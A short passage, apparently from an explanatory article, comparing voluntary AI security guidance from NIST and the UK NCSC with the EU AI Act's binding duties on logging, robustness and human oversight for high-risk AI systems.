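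NIST, the American standards agency, describes its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary, and the British NCSC's warning about "confusable deputies" is also advice. US federal agencies must apply NIST's general catalogue of security controls to their own systems. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting those controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents.

Unlike guidance, legislation can impose legal duties. Once the relevant rules apply, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, to keep logs, withstand attacks and allow human oversight. It doesn't prescribe a reference monitor or any other design, and an assistant that emails budgets would probably not count as high-risk. Developers will also have to help the people overseeing a high-risk system stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much, which is difficult when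 those people answer hundreds of approval requests a day.
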